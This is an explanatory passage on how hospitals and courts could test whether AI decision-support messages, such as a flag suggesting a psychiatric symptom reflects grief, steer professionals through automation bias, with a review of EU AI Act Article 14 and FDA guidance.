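Even a good panel will mislabel some cases, which would distort the test. Suppose it mislabels one case in ten of each kind. If the flag really lowers psychosis diagnoses by 20 points among grieving patients and has no effect among psychotic ones, the measured effects will be 18 points and 2 points. The flag would seem to cause some missed diagnoses, taking up 2 of the 5 points that a 5-point margin allows. Dropping every case on which the panel disagrees would reduce the problem, but a flag may matter most in those cases, so it would be better to report them separately.

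Prompts are harder to test in courts. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that no standard outside the legal procedure can establish that a judicial decision was correct. An appeal court can overturn a sentence, but its ruling is only another legal decision. Researchers therefore can't test the gaze flag by comparing judges' sentences with the correct ones.

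Researchers can ask judges a narrower question, though, such as whether the defendant's lowered eyes show a lack of remorse. In one version of the case, the defendant's sister might testify that he has always lowered his eyes before older people, and the file might contain his letter of apology. In another, he might look everyone else in the eye, and a recorded phone call might capture him boasting about the crime. Because the researchers wrote the facts, they know which reading the evidence supports.

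Judges' sentences can reveal steering even when no single sentence is correct. If all the judges have heard the sister's explanation and read the letter, but those who see the flag give sentences three months shorter than those who see the neutral reminder, the difference is a steering effect.

### Messages that a model words differently each time

Testing one sentence is enough if the software always displays that sentence. But an LLM might write "can be a normal part of mourning" for one patient and "is typical in her culture" for the next. The second wording is much stronger, and a psychiatrist might respond to it differently, so the hospital has to test the range of messages the model produces.

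Testers could start by having the model write several hundred messages for the test cases, using the finished product's settings and instructions. People who don't know the right diagnoses would then check whether each message does things such as name an ethnic group, recommend an action or claim certainty. If one message in 50 contains a serious fault, a sample of 10 has about an 18 percent chance of including at least one example, and a sample of 150 has about a 95 percent chance.

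In the experiment, psychiatrists in the flag group would see messages drawn at random from this collection. The analysis should allow for variation between messages as well as between psychiatrists and patients. Otherwise the researchers might mistake the effect of a few persuasive sentences for the effect of the system.

An LLM's message may also mention details from the patient's notes, which makes it harder to know why the message was persuasive. Researchers could show some psychiatrists a message written for a different bereaved patient, after removing any details that would expose the swap. If this message changes diagnoses as much as one written for the actual patient, the psychiatrists aren't responding to the model's analysis of her.

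A simpler option is for psychiatrists and patients' representatives to approve a fixed set of messages and let the model choose only from those. The hospital could then test every sentence it might display. The messages would fit individual patients less well, and the model could still choose the wrong one.

### Running the software silently before release

Written cases can't show how often the software would display the flag in a real clinic, or for whom. To find out, the hospital could run the software for several months without showing its messages to anyone. The records would show whether flags appear for nearly every immigrant who mentions a dead relative, or never for patients whose notes omit their birthplace.

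Silent running also gives cleaner evidence of whether the flags are right. Clinicians diagnose these patients without seeing the messages, so the flags can't influence the diagnoses that researchers later use to check them. After release, a wrong flag might lead the psychiatrist to record ordinary grief, and the record would then seem to confirm the flag. The diagnoses from a silent period may still be wrong, so the hospital would need to follow at least a sample of the patients.

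This stage can't show how psychiatrists respond, because they don't see the software's output. It also raises an ethical problem if the software detects an urgent danger, such as a voice telling a patient to kill herself. The hospital should decide in advance who will read such warnings and act on them.

### Withholding some messages after release

Once psychiatrists are using the flag, the hospital can keep measuring its effect by withholding it for a small random share of eligible patients. The Dane County bail trial is a model for this, because the court showed the score in some cases and not in others. The software would record each withheld flag so that researchers could compare those patients with similar patients whose flags were shown.

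Withholding the flag from only a few patients makes the comparison slower. If the software withholds it from half the patients, about 700 independent decisions would be enough to detect a shift from 30 to 40 percent. If it withholds the flag from only 10 percent, the hospital needs nearly 1,900 decisions, and more if the same psychiatrists make many of them.

An equal split has a different problem, because how often professionals see a message may affect how they respond to it. In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) model three ways this could happen with risk scores. Judges might follow the scores more readily as they see them in more cases. They might follow them less readily as they see more high-risk warnings or notice more mistakes.

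Suppose software disagrees with a psychiatrist's original decision in 25 percent of cases, always in the same direction. In a trial that shows its messages for half the patients, the psychiatrist follows 40 percent of the messages that disagree, which shifts decisions for those patients by 10 percentage points. When messages appear for everyone after full release, the psychiatrist follows 60 percent, and the shift is 15 points. The trial would therefore underestimate the effect of full release. If frequent messages instead made the psychiatrist less responsive, the trial would overestimate it.

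Raji and Liu applied their models to data from Dane County in which one judge saw the score only in even-numbered cases. In their simulations, changing how the cases were divided among judges altered the estimated effect by up to a factor of ten for some groups of defendants. They built the changes in judges' responsiveness into the simulation, so this result doesn't show that real judges behave this way, but if they do, a trial that randomises only cases could be misleading.

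Raji and Liu recommend studying designs that also randomise decision-makers. A hospital could randomly assign some psychiatrists to see the flag for 90 percent of eligible patients and others to see it for 50 percent. If the two groups respond differently to the flags they see, then how often psychiatrists see flags affects how they respond. Withholding the flag for only 10 percent of patients requires more patients, but staying close to normal use partly makes up for this.

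Psychiatrists should know that the software sometimes withholds flags at random. Otherwise they might take a missing flag as a sign that culture is irrelevant to the patient. Random withholding is acceptable only while nobody knows whether the flag helps. The hospital should show the flag to every psychiatrist if it clearly prevents serious mistakes, and remove it if it causes them.

### Testing again after an update

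A new version of the underlying model can change the wording of the flag's messages, which patients trigger them and how often the messages are wrong. Any of these changes could alter the flag's effect. A more accurate version might also lead psychiatrists to check its output less, so better results from the software alone don't guarantee better decisions.

Repeating the full experiment after every update would cost too much. The hospital could instead keep a private collection of cases and run each new version on it before release. If reviewers can't tell the new messages from the old ones, and the messages appear for the same patients, a small check is probably enough. If the new version begins naming ethnic groups or drops the word "can", the hospital should test it on psychiatrists again.

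The hospital could also use an update to run another trial, giving the new version to half the psychiatrists, chosen at random, a month before the rest. Without this comparison, the hospital might attribute a change in diagnoses to the software when a new group of trainees or a different mix of patients had caused it.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people overseeing a system to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on its output. Providers must also enable them to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

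The gaze flag would probably count as high-risk, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that helps courts interpret facts and apply the law to them. The European Commission gives the example of software that drafts small-claims decisions. Such software is high-risk without exception because it is so close to the decision. The mourning flag's status would depend largely on whether EU law treats the software as a medical device.

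Article 14 doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as courts, and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by existing product-safety laws, citing delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision. Most systems already in use by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, so an update could bring an older tool under the law. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

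Laux and Ruschemeier observe that the Act requires providers to make awareness of automation bias possible, but not to reduce the bias. The older research on pilots and other operators found that instructions alone don't prevent it, so an on-screen warning that "AI can be wrong" might increase awareness without changing any diagnoses. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act's requirement of effective oversight should oblige providers to check that their measures work, but the courts may not agree.

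Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that anyone could easily prove a violation. It is rarely possible to tell from one bad decision whether automation bias caused it, and recreating the circumstances as an experiment would be slow and expensive. They expect courts to rely on experts, who might look at how quickly people approved the software's output. A provider that had already compared the flag with a neutral reminder would have much better evidence. They suggest that such testing could become the "gold standard", but expect the cost to make European lawmakers reluctant to require it for every high-risk system.

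### What American guidance and reporting standards ask for

In the United States, much decision-support software needs no FDA review. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that in 2016 Congress exempted decision-support software that meets four criteria from the definition of a medical device. The FDA issued its current guidance on these criteria on 29 January 2026, replacing a version published three weeks earlier. The guidance isn't binding, and it doesn't cover software for judges.

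The fourth criterion is the most relevant to automation bias. The developer must intend the software to let health professionals review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. The FDA recommends explaining in plain language how the software works, which data it relies on and how well it performed in clinical studies. It also recommends showing what is unknown about the patient. For the bereaved woman, the developer might add "The notes do not record what the voice says" to the flag, which could prompt the psychiatrist to ask her.

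According to the National Law Review, the FDA's 2026 guidance also removed most of the language that made software for time-critical decisions automatically fail the third criterion, and the agency now considers urgency and the level of automation under the fourth. Software for critical, time-sensitive tasks still doesn't qualify for the exemption. The mourning flag is rarely that urgent, so it might well qualify if it met the other criteria.

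The FDA says developers may need usability testing "in some cases" to find out whether they meet the fourth criterion. Such a test might show that psychiatrists can find and understand the evidence behind the mourning flag, without necessarily showing that they look at it when busy or reject the flag when it is wrong. A developer could therefore satisfy the guidance without comparing diagnoses made with and without the flag.

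Researchers who test the software with real patients can also follow DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline by Vasey and colleagues for reporting early clinical studies of AI decision support. It covers the stage between laboratory testing and a large trial. The items to report include how often users agreed with the software, why they departed from its recommendations, what errors occurred and whether the software changed during the study.

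DECIDE-AI helps readers judge a study, but it doesn't set a pass mark or require a particular design. Researchers may not follow it closely. Raji and Liu cite a review of 41 randomised trials of AI in healthcare that found poor adherence to similar guidelines for full trials. For the mourning flag, researchers should report how often psychiatrists accepted it when the patient was grieving and, separately, when she was psychotic, for each background they tested. A single rate of agreement would hide the difference between these cases, which is the most useful result.
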